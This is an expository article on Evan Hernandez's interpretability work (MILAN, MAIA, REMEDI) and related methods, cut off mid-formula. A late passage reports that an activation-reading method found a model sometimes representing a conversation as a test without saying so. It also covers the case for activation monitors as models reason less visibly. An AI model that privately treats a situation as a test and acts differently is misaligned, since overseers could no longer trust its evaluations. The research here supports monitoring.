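# Evan Hernandez on automated interpretability and on editing knowledge in language models

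## Evan Hernandez and his case for interpretability as a safety tool

Evan Hernandez is a computer scientist who studies interpretability, or how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs. As a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2019 to 2024, he worked on getting one model to describe in plain English what the parts of another model do, and on reading and changing the facts that a language model represents. He and his co-authors developed three methods for this. MILAN writes descriptions of single units in image-processing networks. REMEDI changes what a language model represents about a person or thing while the model runs. Linear relational embeddings read facts out of a language model with a simple formula.

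### Career

Hernandez took a degree in computer science and mathematics at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He then worked at Google as a software engineer and contributed to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, according to a speaker's biography, Underline's *Evan Hernandez*. His adviser at MIT was Jacob Andreas, who studies language and machine learning. MIT CSAIL's *Evan Hernandez*, a profile last updated in February 2020, gives his topic as grounded language learning (tying words to the things they refer to) and lists interpretability among his wider interests. By his third year, interpretability had become his main subject. His first graduate thesis, *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), was on MILAN, and his doctoral thesis was *Automated Interpretation of Machine Learning Models* (2024).

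He then went to OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search and information service for clinicians. Andreas records the move in a CV, and OpenEvidence lists Hernandez on its team page. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies, gives his title as Chief Scientist but says he joined in 2021, which seems to conflict with the CV unless he held both positions at once. One of his MILAN co-authors, Sarah Schwettmann, later co-founded Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

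### Neurons, layers and hidden representations

A neural network is a long series of calculations. Its smallest part, a neuron, takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes on a single number, its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the output of the one before. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values, and a neuron several layers later may have a high activation only where the picture shows a dog's ear.

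A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and every layer rewrites that list using information from other tokens. The token "bank" therefore ends up with different numbers in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. The list for one token at one layer is called that token's hidden representation.

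A hidden representation is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Each neuron is one axis of that space. A property such as "plural" might line up with an axis, so that a single neuron tracks it, or it might lie along a direction that combines small contributions from hundreds of neurons.

Most of Hernandez's experiments on language used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters (learned weights) that Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki released in May 2021. They trained it on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text. Anyone can download its weights, and experiments like these need that access because they read and overwrite numbers in the middle of the model's computation. GPT-J is tiny by present standards and was already behind when the REMEDI paper appeared. In that paper, *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language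 Models*, Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023) concede that GPT-4 mostly handled their test prompts correctly without help, but add that the strongest models still made the same kinds of mistake, in subtler ways and on more complex prompts.

### Reading a property and showing that the model uses it

Researchers test whether a hidden representation encodes a property by training a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts the property from the representation's vector alone. For example, if a probe correctly predicts whether nouns outside its training data are singular or plural, their vectors must contain that information in some form.

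A successful probe shows that information is present in a language model's representations, but it does not show that the model relies on it. Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, point to an experiment by Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy, who built datasets on which a model could do its task without certain linguistic features. Probes found those features in the model's representations anyway.

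An intervention tests the stronger claim. The experimenter alters the hidden representation partway through a run, lets the model continue, and checks whether the output changes. If erasing the information about grammatical number doesn't change the model's choice of verb, the model was not relying on that information, at least not in that place.

The 2021 paper does both. Its subjects were ELMo and BERT, two language models from 2018, and its question was geometric: how small a slice of the representation space holds a given grammatical property? BERT's hidden representations have 768 numbers each. Hernandez and Andreas multiplied them by a matrix, Π_d, that squeezes the 768 numbers down to d new ones, each a weighted mix of the originals. They then looked for the smallest d that satisfies

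S(g(R), f(W)) − S(g′(Π_d R), f(W)) ≤ α

Here R is the set of full representations, f(W) gives the correct labels for the words W, g is a probe on the full representations, g′ is a probe on the squeezed ones, and S is accuracy on held-out words. With α set at 0.05, the squeezed version passes if its probe's accuracy is within five percentage points of the best probe's. Standard training cannot search for d directly, so they trained a new matrix and a new probe for every value from 1 to 32, then for 64, 128 and upward.

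Using only 6 dimensions from BERT's fourth layer, a probe could name a word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, 88% of the time. Across the five layers examined, part of speech took between 4 and 10 dimensions. Finding the word on which another word grammatically depends was harder and took 13 to 20.

Hernandez and Andreas ran a control with arbitrary tags to test whether a flexible probe could find anything in a handful of dimensions. For part of speech, the arbitrary version needed 26 dimensions in BERT's initial word embeddings and 128 or 256 in the later layers, so the compactness of the real task comes from grammar rather than from the probe. The control for grammatical dependence, however, was about as compact as the real task. They attribute this to the control having only three labels, which made it too easy.

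They also asked whether these compact properties are confined to a few neurons, and mostly they are not. When they zeroed BERT's neurons one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the probe least, they had to keep more than half of the 768 to preserve accuracy. That number is an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller set. Still, the result is in tension with any plan to explain a network neuron by neuron, as MILAN does. If BERT spreads something as simple as part of speech over hundreds of neurons, an accurate description of every neuron could still miss it. But MILAN describes image networks, where earlier researchers had found many neurons with one recognisable function, so I read this more as a warning about language models than as a refutation of the approach.

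For the intervention, Hernandez and Andreas found the smallest subspace that distinguishes verb forms (3 dimensions) and the smallest that distinguishes noun forms (4 dimensions). They erased each from BERT's last layer with the projection N = I − UUᵀ, where the columns of U span the unwanted subspace and I is the identity matrix. This removes the part of each vector that lies inside the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. The test sentences put a misleading noun between subject and verb, as in "The author that the senators hurt is okay". Hernandez and Andreas hid either the subject or the verb and compared the probabilities BERT assigned to the correct and incorrect forms.

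Erasing the noun subspace made BERT worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" and had little effect on its choice of verb. Erasing the verb subspace did the reverse. Both edits largely preserved the coarser distinction between nouns and other words. The total probability on nouns in the subject slot was 0.85 before the edits and 0.82 after the edit that lowered it more. Each edit removed fewer than 1% of the dimensions of one word's representation at one layer.

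That is good evidence that BERT's predictions depend on these few dimensions, but the demonstration was small, using three groups of 13 sentences, in four variants each. The erasure also came immediately before BERT produces its word probabilities, so we learn little from it about what the earlier layers do with the same information. Erasing a distinction is also easier than writing in a new fact of one's choosing, as REMEDI attempts to do.

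### The case in four premises

Hernandez's argument that work of this kind makes AI safer is scattered over papers, theses and one interview. Put together, it comes to something like this:

1. A machine can describe the parts of a network at a scale that human inspectors cannot reach.
2. The descriptions reveal things that nobody expected the network to have learned.
3. People can change a model's internal states precisely, altering one thing and leaving the rest alone.
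4. Internal states can expose errors that the output hides.

The numbering and wording are a reconstruction. If all four hold, a developer could audit a model before release, fix the problems the audit found, and catch some of the model's mistakes during use before they reached anyone. "Safer" here mostly means more reliable. The doctoral thesis opens with models already in commercial use and the need to audit, debug and test them, and its abstract does not mention models that scheme or resist control.

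Hernandez argues the first premise more fully in his own name than any other. In his thesis abstract, he says that interpretability has depended on people running experiments by hand or on their prior guesses about what a model has learned. He proposes to "use ML models to interpret ML models", and he expects the explanations to improve as the explaining models do. The obvious worry is that the explaining model is itself opaque, so researchers would be relying on one model they don't understand to explain another.

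In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann, Bau and colleagues (2022) warn that MILAN's captioning model may behave unexpectedly on material far from its training data, and call its descriptions partial and potentially noisy. They conclude that MILAN "complements, rather than replaces" formal verification (mathematical proof that a network has some stated property) and careful expert review of predictions and datasets. This claim is much more modest than the premise might suggest. A developer who took it seriously would treat a generated description as something to investigate further.

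Hernandez stated the second premise himself in MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* (January 2022), where he described a user who hands over a model and wants to learn whether there is "something my model knows about that I would not have expected". The reasoning is sound up to a point. Earlier labelling tools matched each neuron against a fixed list of concepts, so they could find only what someone had thought to include. Free-form descriptions aren't limited to a list, but they inherit any blind spots the captioning model has.

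His example was a set of image classifiers that contained neurons responding to faces, even though all human faces in their training pictures had been blurred. He went further, saying "we hypothesize" that some of these neurons are very sensitive to particular demographic groups. This claim is stronger in some texts than in others. In the abstract of his 2022 thesis, Hernandez mentions neurons sensitive to "protected categories like race and gender". The abstract of the joint paper mentions only human faces, and its main text describes some neurons that "appear" to favour female or Asian faces. The cautious wording seems right to me, because people judged the pattern by looking at sample images.

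The third premise rests on co-authored text, as does the sentence in which Hernandez comes closest to making a safety argument. In the ethics statement of the REMEDI paper, Hernandez and colleagues accept that better control over a language model's output would also help people who want harmful or misleading text. They still believe that language models "pose a greater risk uncontrolled", because incoherent or false output would then go straight to users of trusted applications, but they do not weigh the two risks against each other. The argument is plausible for a company that edits its own model behind its own interface, but weaker for a model whose weights anyone can download, such as GPT-J, because a malicious user has the same editing tool as everyone else.

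The fourth premise has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, a model represents the truth internally while its output is false, and a tool that reads the internals catches the discrepancy. The REMEDI paper mentions work by Collin Burns and co-authors that looks for internal signs of truth in roughly this way, but REMEDI was not built to detect such discrepancies. It supports the weak reading. It checks whether a fact is missing from the model's representation of, say, a person, and if so predicts that the model will get that fact wrong. This could still be useful, since a fluent wrong answer looks much like a fluent right one. But the user has to supply both the correct fact and a wrong alternative for comparison, and Hernandez and colleagues admit that neither may be available in practice.

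Hernandez supports the first two premises in his own words, in the interview and the theses. The last two appear under his name alone only in a phrase of his doctoral abstract about manipulating internal representations "to predict and correct errors". The remarks on uncontrolled models have three authors, and those on formal verification have six.

The argument also involves a step from the four premises to the conclusion, which Andreas identified when he spoke to MIT News about MILAN. He said the ultimate test of any such technique is whether it helps people make better decisions about when and how to deploy AI systems. He added that researchers were "still a long way off" from passing that test across the board, but he was optimistic that MILAN would be a useful part of the toolbox.

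## Describing neurons in words: MILAN and MAIA

A good description of a neuron is true of the images that activate it and also specific to them. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier activates most strongly on the left ears of German shepherds. "A dog" is true of those images, but also of the images that activate many other neurons, so a developer learns little about this one from it. MILAN, short for mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons, searches for a description that meets both conditions.

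### How MILAN chooses a description

The procedure starts from the neuron's exemplar set, the image regions that activate it most strongly. In principle, the set contains every image patch x for which f(x) > η, where f(x) is the neuron's activation and η is a threshold. Nobody can list every possible patch, so in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* Hernandez and his co-authors ran a large collection of images through each network and kept the 15 images that activated each neuron most. A mask on each image marks the region where the activation exceeded the neuron's 99th percentile.

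They then needed examples of how people describe such regions. Ordinary caption collections were unsuitable because they describe the whole scene in a single picture. The team built exemplar sets for 20,000 neurons in seven networks: four image classifiers, two image generators and DINO, a network that learned from unlabelled pictures. For each set, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each wrote one sentence about what the highlighted regions showed. They earned 8 cents a sentence and took about 30 seconds. The resulting 60,000 descriptions make up the MILANNOTATIONS dataset.

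Two models are trained on this dataset. A captioning model estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person would use the description d for the exemplar set E. It uses features from several layers of a pretrained image classifier, which capture both textures and whole objects, and gives most weight to the regions inside the masks. A small language model, which receives no images, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use d for an arbitrary neuron.

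For a new neuron, the captioning model proposes 50 likely descriptions. MILAN picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d|E) − λ log p(d), with λ = 0.2

The first term rewards descriptions that fit the images, and the second penalises common ones. With λ = 1, the formula would be pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than chance predicts. But at that strength, the penalty falls on ordinary words such as "the" and the descriptions stop being fluent English, so Hernandez and his co-authors set λ to 0.2.

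Suppose "a dog" has log p(d|E) = −1.0 and log p(d) = −2.0, while "left ears of German shepherds" has −1.5 and −9.0. Under the captioning model alone, "a dog" would score higher, at −1.0 against −1.5. Under the full score, "a dog" gets −1.0 + 0.4 = −0.6 and the longer phrase gets −1.5 + 1.8 = +0.3, so the longer phrase is selected.

### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN on unfamiliar networks, Hernandez and his co-authors trained it on all but one of the annotated networks, then compared its descriptions of neurons in the held-out network with those people had written. They used BERTScore, which rates the similarity of two sentences using BERT's representations of their words, so near-synonyms count as partial matches. Across four classifiers, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38. NetDissect, which gives each neuron one label from a fixed list, scored 0.21 to 0.25. Compositional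 Explanations, which combines such labels into logical formulas, scored 0.01 to 0.03.

These comparisons somewhat favor MILAN, because an accurate formula can still look nothing like a sentence that a Mechanical Turk worker would write. The captioning model without the penalty term is a fairer baseline, and it scored 0.27 to 0.34. Adding the penalty improved the score on all four networks, by 0.01 to 0.08.

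The human descriptions are also an unreliable standard, since the annotators' agreement with one another on the same measure was only 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. MILAN was designed to be specific, but its descriptions were shorter than the human ones it learned from (2.7 words against 4.5) and used a much narrower vocabulary (about 1,000 different words against 4,600). Its captioning model was also soon outperformed. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average BERTScore on this dataset of 0.362 for MILAN, 0.381 for ClipCap, a general image captioner, and 0.382 for its own method.

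Some of MILAN's errors are odd. It labelled a neuron "noodle dishes" where a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". It described sea life as "similar color patterns", and labelled another neuron "athletes" when the highlighted regions showed the crowd. Hernandez and his co-authors call these agreement tests a sanity check and say the method should be judged by whether it gives people something to act on. *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, adds that MILAN depends on its hand-labelled dataset and is hard to apply to tasks beyond it.

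### Three uses

The team first used MILAN to study which sorts of neuron matter most to a classifier. They had it describe every neuron in ResNet18, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, and ranked the neurons by features of the descriptions, such as the number of adjectives. They then switched neurons off in that order, 2% at a time, and measured accuracy. Removing neurons with many adjectives or prepositions in their descriptions hurt accuracy much more than removing neurons at random, while removing neurons whose descriptions joined unrelated things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes", hurt less. Since this test measures the network's behaviour directly, the results are decent evidence that the descriptions capture something real about the neurons, at least on average over many of them.

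The second was the audit for faces that Hernandez described to MIT News. Other researchers had trained 12 classifiers on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. The team used MILAN to describe neurons in these classifiers and in matching ones trained on the unblurred images. They searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected every hit by hand. They counted 213 neurons selective for human faces in the networks trained on unblurred images and 142 in those trained on blurred faces.

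The 142 neurons may have learned to respond to human faces from faces that the blurring missed. They may also have learned from animals such as dogs, which are common in ImageNet and whose faces nobody blurred. A neuron that learned to detect two eyes above a nose on dogs might well respond to people too. The hand inspection makes it unlikely that the team miscounted animal detectors as human ones, but it can't show how a neuron came to respond to human faces. The write-up of the audit discusses neither explanation.

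The practical warning holds under both explanations, since these networks do respond to faces, but each calls for a different remedy. Better blurring would fix the problem of missed faces but wouldn't change what a network learns from images of dogs. The count of 142 neurons omits any face neuron that MILAN described without the search keywords, and the team did not test whether the classifiers' decisions depended on the neurons it found.

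The third use was to make an image classifier less sensitive to misleading text. The team trained a new ResNet18 on pictures from ten ImageNet classes, half of which had the correct class name printed in a corner, then tested it on pictures with a random and usually wrong name. Accuracy was 58.8%, against 69.9% on pictures without misleading text. The team used MILAN's descriptions to identify 300 text-related neurons among 1,024. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading pictures by 4.9 points.

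However, the team had used misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting. A developer who hadn't foreseen the problem wouldn't have such pictures. Without them, the gain was 3.1 points, a little over a quarter of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text. MILAN's descriptions did help, because deleting neurons in a similar order without regard to them gained less than one point. But someone first had to suspect printed text and search for the word.

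### What the strongest activations leave out

The main objection to MILAN is that its input, a neuron's 15 top images, shows only what the neuron responds to most strongly. If a neuron responds to trains and, slightly less, to dogs, all 15 images might be of trains, and even a perfect caption of them would be a bad description of the neuron. The images also can't separate things that occur together. If they show sheep in grassy fields, the neuron might be responding to the grass, the sheep, or only the combination.

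Hernandez and his co-authors acknowledge this in their impact statement, where they write that exemplar-based explanations "have known shortcomings" and that the descriptions rest on a fixed number of representative inputs. They cite work by Tolga Bolukbasi and co-authors on an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. A better captioning model would not remove the problem, because the missing information isn't in the 15 images.

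### MAIA: an agent that runs experiments

A human researcher who suspected that a neuron was responding to the grass in pictures of sheep would find a picture of grass without sheep and measure the neuron's activation. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) automated this kind of test in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. Hernandez was the fifth of the paper's seven authors. The system, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes both text and images, to write short Python programs that run experiments on another network.

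The programs can call a few tools. One returns the 15 ImageNet pictures that activate the neuron most, which is roughly all the evidence MILAN uses. Others generate a new picture from a text prompt or edit an existing one, for example by replacing a bowtie with a plain shirt. MAIA measures the neuron's activation on the new pictures, revises its hypotheses and writes the next program, until it settles on a description. To limit confirmation bias, the team also let MAIA pass images to a fresh copy of GPT-4V that has no record of the earlier experiments.

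For comparison, eight interpretability researchers described some of the same neurons with the same tools. Crowd workers then read a description and tried to pick which of four sets of images strongly activated the neuron. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Network | MILAN's descriptions | MAIA's | Human experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66.0% | 78.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 57.2% | 65.2% | 69.6% |
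| DINO | 48.0% | 67.4% | 81.2% |

Real neurons have no known correct description, so the team also built artificial ones from an object detector and specified their behaviour. One might respond to trains or instruments, another to a dog only where there is also a leash. Judges who saw the true rule preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the human experts' 53% of the time.

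MAIA may do better than MILAN because it runs experiments, or just because GPT-4V is far more capable than MILAN's captioner. In another test, Rott Shaham and colleagues generated images to fit each description and measured how strongly the neuron responded. CLIP-Dissect, which runs no experiments, came close to MAIA on two of the three networks, with average activations of 3.37 against 3.50 on ResNet-152 and 3.36 against 3.41 on CLIP. It was far behind on DINO, at 0.44 against 1.93.

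The best evidence that MAIA's experiments help comes from a repair task like MILAN's. The team trained a classifier on four dog breeds, each usually shown against its own type of background, and tested it with the backgrounds changed. They then kept only the neurons that seemed to track the dog and refitted the last step of the classifier. Accuracy rose from 73.1% to 83.7% when MAIA chose the neurons, and to 78.6% when the choice was based on MILAN's captions. When GPT-4V captioned the top images without running experiments, accuracy fell to 69.0%. The experiments were not the only difference between the methods, because the selection instructions differed too. MAIA had to judge whether each neuron was robust to a change of background, whereas for the captions a person kept the neurons whose description mentioned dogs.

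MAIA made mistakes that a careless human researcher might make. In one case it generated a single underwater picture with a higher activation than any real photograph, ran no further tests, and gave much too narrow a description. Its image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or none at all, and the faulty pictures led to wrong conclusions. With Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro in place of GPT-4V, the system reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat that had never been generated. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA needs human supervision, and that its failure to find a problem is not evidence that none exists.

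MAIA only partly overcomes the objection to top-activating images. It can test whether a neuron responds to the grass or the sheep, but it is instructed to look for the concepts that "maximally activate" the neuron and to revise a hypothesis only when a new image gives a higher activation than before. This keeps it focused on the top of the activation range. Describing what activates a neuron also doesn't explain what later layers do with the result.

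Other researchers still use MAIA's design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts the toolkit for newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lets the agent reuse results from earlier experiments. In *AnyBottle* (2026), a version of MAIA labels visual concepts inside image models and has to reach a conclusion after 25 rounds.

### Testing descriptions in language models

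Language models have many more neurons than the networks MILAN described, and researchers usually test a description of a language model's neuron by checking whether it predicts the neuron's behaviour. Steven Bills and co-authors at OpenAI established the method in 2023. One model writes a description, and a second model, the simulator, uses only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. According to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, the scores improved slowly as the describing model grew and fell sharply as the model under study grew. This is a problem for a safety tool, because people most want to audit the largest models.

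In 2024, Dami Choi, Vincent Huang, Kevin Meng and colleagues at Transluce trained a model to write neuron descriptions and released descriptions for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The author list includes Schwettmann but not Hernandez.

In November 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire reported much better results on a larger model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had agents run experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. Random text is easy to rule out, so their ablation test is more informative. In that test they switched a neuron off and then filled in activations simulated from its description, which undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo. They also wrote passages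 that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. If that is typical, the objection to MILAN's focus on the strongest activations is weaker than it seemed, although a method modelled on MILAN would still miss the negative extreme. The results also partly answer the worry that language models spread simple properties over hundreds of neurons, as Hernandez and Andreas found for part of speech in BERT, but it is unsettled how far this answer generalises. In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters are now understandable, and calls this a working hypothesis.

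### Translating whole activation patterns into text

Another line of work describes the whole vector of activations at one token instead of a single neuron. Researchers first did this by training a model to answer questions about another model's activations in cases where they already knew the answer, for example because it was in the prompt. This limits the training data to things that someone can check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this limit in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

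Their method uses two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector h into a text z. The other, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of h, AR(z), from the text alone. Training reduces the average squared distance ‖h − AR(z)‖². This has an effect similar to that of MILAN's two conditions, but without any human descriptions, because it penalizes false texts, which lead to the wrong vector, and vague texts, which fit too many vectors. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

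That formula doesn't require the text to be readable, or to mean what it appears to mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues keep it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting from them. To test whether the text was causally connected to the model's behaviour, they took a case where Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit theme to a mouse theme in the text, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The edit worked about half the time.

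The method has helped with real audits. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the texts suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The team then found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. The texts also indicated that the model sometimes represented a conversation as a test without mentioning it. However, the texts contain false details, such as a particular king where the input mentions only a dynasty, so the team reads them for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens and checks important findings by other means.

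Anthropic's interpretability team had also changed its priorities by December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms, built from interpretable components, but now favours work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

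## Changing what a language model represents about an entity: REMEDI

The simplest way to make a language model treat a new fact as true is to put the fact in the prompt, but this doesn't always work. Weight editing changes the model's stored parameters, so the new fact affects every later use. Representation editing changes a token's hidden representation while the model runs, without changing the weights, so the edit lasts only for that run. REMEDI (representation mediation) is a representation editing method from 2023.

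Hernandez and colleagues begin with a case where prompting fails. They gave GPT-J a sentence about Anita's legal office on the lower Eastern Shore, followed by "Anita has the occupation of". GPT-J continued with "a Licensed Practical Nurse", then added that she had been practicing law for over 30 years. It evidently used some of the information in the prompt, but not when naming her occupation. After a REMEDI edit, GPT-J described Anita as an attorney and a member of the American Bar Association.

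### How the edit works

REMEDI replaces the model's representation of the entity, in this case the token "Anita", with

z = h_entity + W·h_attr + b

h_entity is GPT-J's vector for the last token of the entity's name at one chosen layer. To get h_attr, REMEDI runs GPT-J on text that states the attribute, such as "is a lawyer", and averages the vectors of those words. REMEDI trains only the matrix W and the offset b, which convert that average into a vector that can be added to h_entity. It uses the same W and b for every entity and attribute in a dataset, so a user can insert a new fact without further training.

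Because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, Hernandez and colleagues trained W and b on the model's output instead. Each training example has a context ("John went to work at"), an attribute ("plays the oboe") and a target completion ("the concert hall"). The procedure inserts z, runs the rest of GPT-J and adjusts W and b to reduce

L = L_tgt + λ₁·L_prior + λ₂·L_KL

- L_tgt is the negative log probability of the target. Without it, the edit could encode the attribute in a form that has no effect on what GPT-J writes.
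- L_prior is the log probability of the old answer, so reducing it makes that answer less likely. It stops a strong association, such as London Bridge with London, from surviving the edit.
- L_KL measures how far the edit shifts the model's predictions for the words between the entity and the answer. It rules out a degenerate solution in which the model predicts "the concert hall" everywhere.

For people like Anita, the team left out L_prior, because GPT-J has no earlier beliefs about a stranger's job.

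### Results on GPT-J

The occupation test used short biographies from the web. GPT-J received one sentence from each, with only the person's first name, and ranked 28 occupations. It ranked the correct occupation first 55% of the time, and REMEDI raised this to 71%. With no biography in the prompt, REMEDI raised accuracy from 5%, close to chance, to 66%. REMEDI used no extra information about the person, since h_attr came from the same sentence.

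The comparison is a little uneven because the editor had learned from 5,000 biographies with labelled occupations, while the plain prompt contained no examples. Some of the gain may come from learning how biographies map onto 28 labels. The gain from editing with the biography present also nearly disappeared in a better model, Llama-2-13b, whose accuracy rose from 71% to 72%. Without the biography, editing raised its accuracy from 4% to 64%. REMEDI could still insert a fact into the larger model, but that model made few reading errors for it to correct.

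The second test used COUNTERFACT, a set of 21,919 false facts that Meng, Bau and colleagues built to evaluate their weight-editing method, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). One record changes Megan Rapinoe's sport from soccer to tennis. The test has four measures, and higher is better on all of them. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Neighbourhood is meant to show whether predictions about similar entities stay the same. Consistency compares the model's text with Wikipedia articles about other things that do have the new attribute. Essence compares the model's descriptions of the entity before and after the edit.

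| Method | Efficacy | Neighbourhood | Consistency | Essence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact in the prompt | 80.2 | 100.0 | 21.6 | 40.5 |
| REMEDI | 98.2 | 100.0 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 10.6 | 23.5 | 28.6 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 79.1 | 43.0 | 27.0 |

REMEDI clearly beats prompting on efficacy, and it still scored 95.5 on attributes absent from its training data. Hernandez and colleagues write that it preserves most of an entity's original features, but its essence score is the lowest of the four.

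The perfect neighbourhood score is weak evidence that the edit is precise. REMEDI changes a token's representation only where the text mentions the chosen entity, so a prompt about a different footballer runs through an unmodified model. Prompting scores 100 for the same reason. In practice, someone would have to decide which mentions to edit, including pronouns and nicknames. COUNTERFACT makes this easy by putting the name at the start of the prompt.

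The comparison also makes ROME look worse than it is. Hernandez and colleagues write that ROME changes facts about related entities about 21% of the time. But Meng and colleagues report that GPT-J's neighbourhood score was only 83.0 before any edit and 78.9 after ROME, so most of the shortfall from 100 existed before the edit.

### Was Euler born in Venice?

When the prompt stated that Leonhard Euler's field was opera, GPT-J still described him as a prolific mathematician. After a REMEDI edit meant to change only his field, it described him as an opera composer who was born in Venice and studied in Rome. Hernandez and colleagues concede that the output has lost some of Euler's identity as a Swiss academic, but add that it reflects "implicit correlations between facts", since opera is more closely associated with Italy than with Switzerland.

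Whether Venice is an error depends on what the edit is supposed to mean. If we know only that a man composed operas in the 18th century, we should think it more likely that he was Italian. But Euler would still have been born in Basel if he had taken up opera. A developer who wants to correct one fact about a known person wants the birthplace to stay the same, so for that purpose Venice is an error. Venice is also a guess, though the model outputs it as a fact.

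The evidence that the edited model makes sound inferences is stronger for ordinary nouns. Hernandez and colleagues took concepts such as olives and airplanes, along with the features people associate with them, and inserted new features. An olive made of metal, for example, should also be shiny and inedible. On average, the probability of features correlated with the inserted one rose by 7.1 percentage points, compared with 0.4 when the prompt stated the new feature, and the probability of unrelated features barely changed. The correlation between GPT-J's probabilities for the related features and human judgments rose from 0.11 to 0.29, which is still weak.

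Other side effects are clearly errors. After an edit that changed Wiener schnitzel's origin to Japan, the model described it as an anime series. An edit that changed the network of the sitcom *My Name Is Earl* to CBS also changed its broadcast dates to 1972 and 1973.

One possible reason is that the added vector, W·h_attr + b, is calculated without h_entity, so it can barely depend on which of Euler's other properties should be preserved. On COUNTERFACT, the vector was also substantially larger than the representation it modified. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that an edit may need to be this large for later layers to attend to it, but adding such a large vector seems likely to obscure much of the original information.

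### The same vectors as error detectors

If adding a vector makes GPT-J treat London Bridge as being in London, then the unedited representation of London Bridge should already resemble that vector when the model knows the fact. REMEDI measures the resemblance with a dot product, which is larger when two vectors point the same way. It calculates d_attr = W·h_attr + b for the right attribute (in London) and d_dist in the same way for a rival (in Arizona). It predicts an error when

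h_entity · d_dist > h_entity · d_attr

The team tested this on facts from GPT-J's training and on new facts stated in the prompt. They scored it with φ, a correlation between predicted and actual errors that is 0 for an uninformative detector and 1 for a perfect one. REMEDI scored 0.26 on facts from training and 0.24 on facts in the prompt. A detector trained directly on a labelled record of GPT-J's errors scored 0.93 on both. On Llama-2-13b, REMEDI scored 0.19 and 0.07, respectively.

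The paper also reports F1, which combines the share of flagged cases that are real errors with the share of real errors that are flagged. On background facts, REMEDI's F1 was 0.39, while the same procedure on a GPT-J with random weights had an F1 of 0.54 but a φ of only 0.09.

F1 is misleading here because it ignores cases correctly left unflagged and rises when errors are more common. GPT-J got 816 of the 5,000 test facts wrong, or 16%, so flagging cases by coin toss would give an F1 of about 0.25. An untrained model presumably gets about half wrong, so the same coin toss would give about 0.5.

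Even with a much better score, the detector would not be very practical, because it needs the right answer in advance, and anyone who can supply that can often just check the output. Hernandez and his coauthors also acknowledge that REMEDI needs training data. They used thousands of examples, each with a prompt, an entity, an attribute and a target word.

### Where a model keeps its facts

A successful edit might suggest where a fact was stored, and Meng and colleagues made this argument for ROME. Each layer of a GPT-style model has an attention part, which carries information between tokens, and an MLP part, which transforms each token's vector separately. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's vectors so that the model no longer predicted the answer, "Seattle". They then restored the original vector at one token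 and one layer and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state of the subject's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about the subject.

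ROME treats one MLP weight matrix W (unrelated to REMEDI's W) as a lookup table that returns a value vector for each key vector. It finds a key k\* that stands for the subject and a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer. It then changes the matrix to

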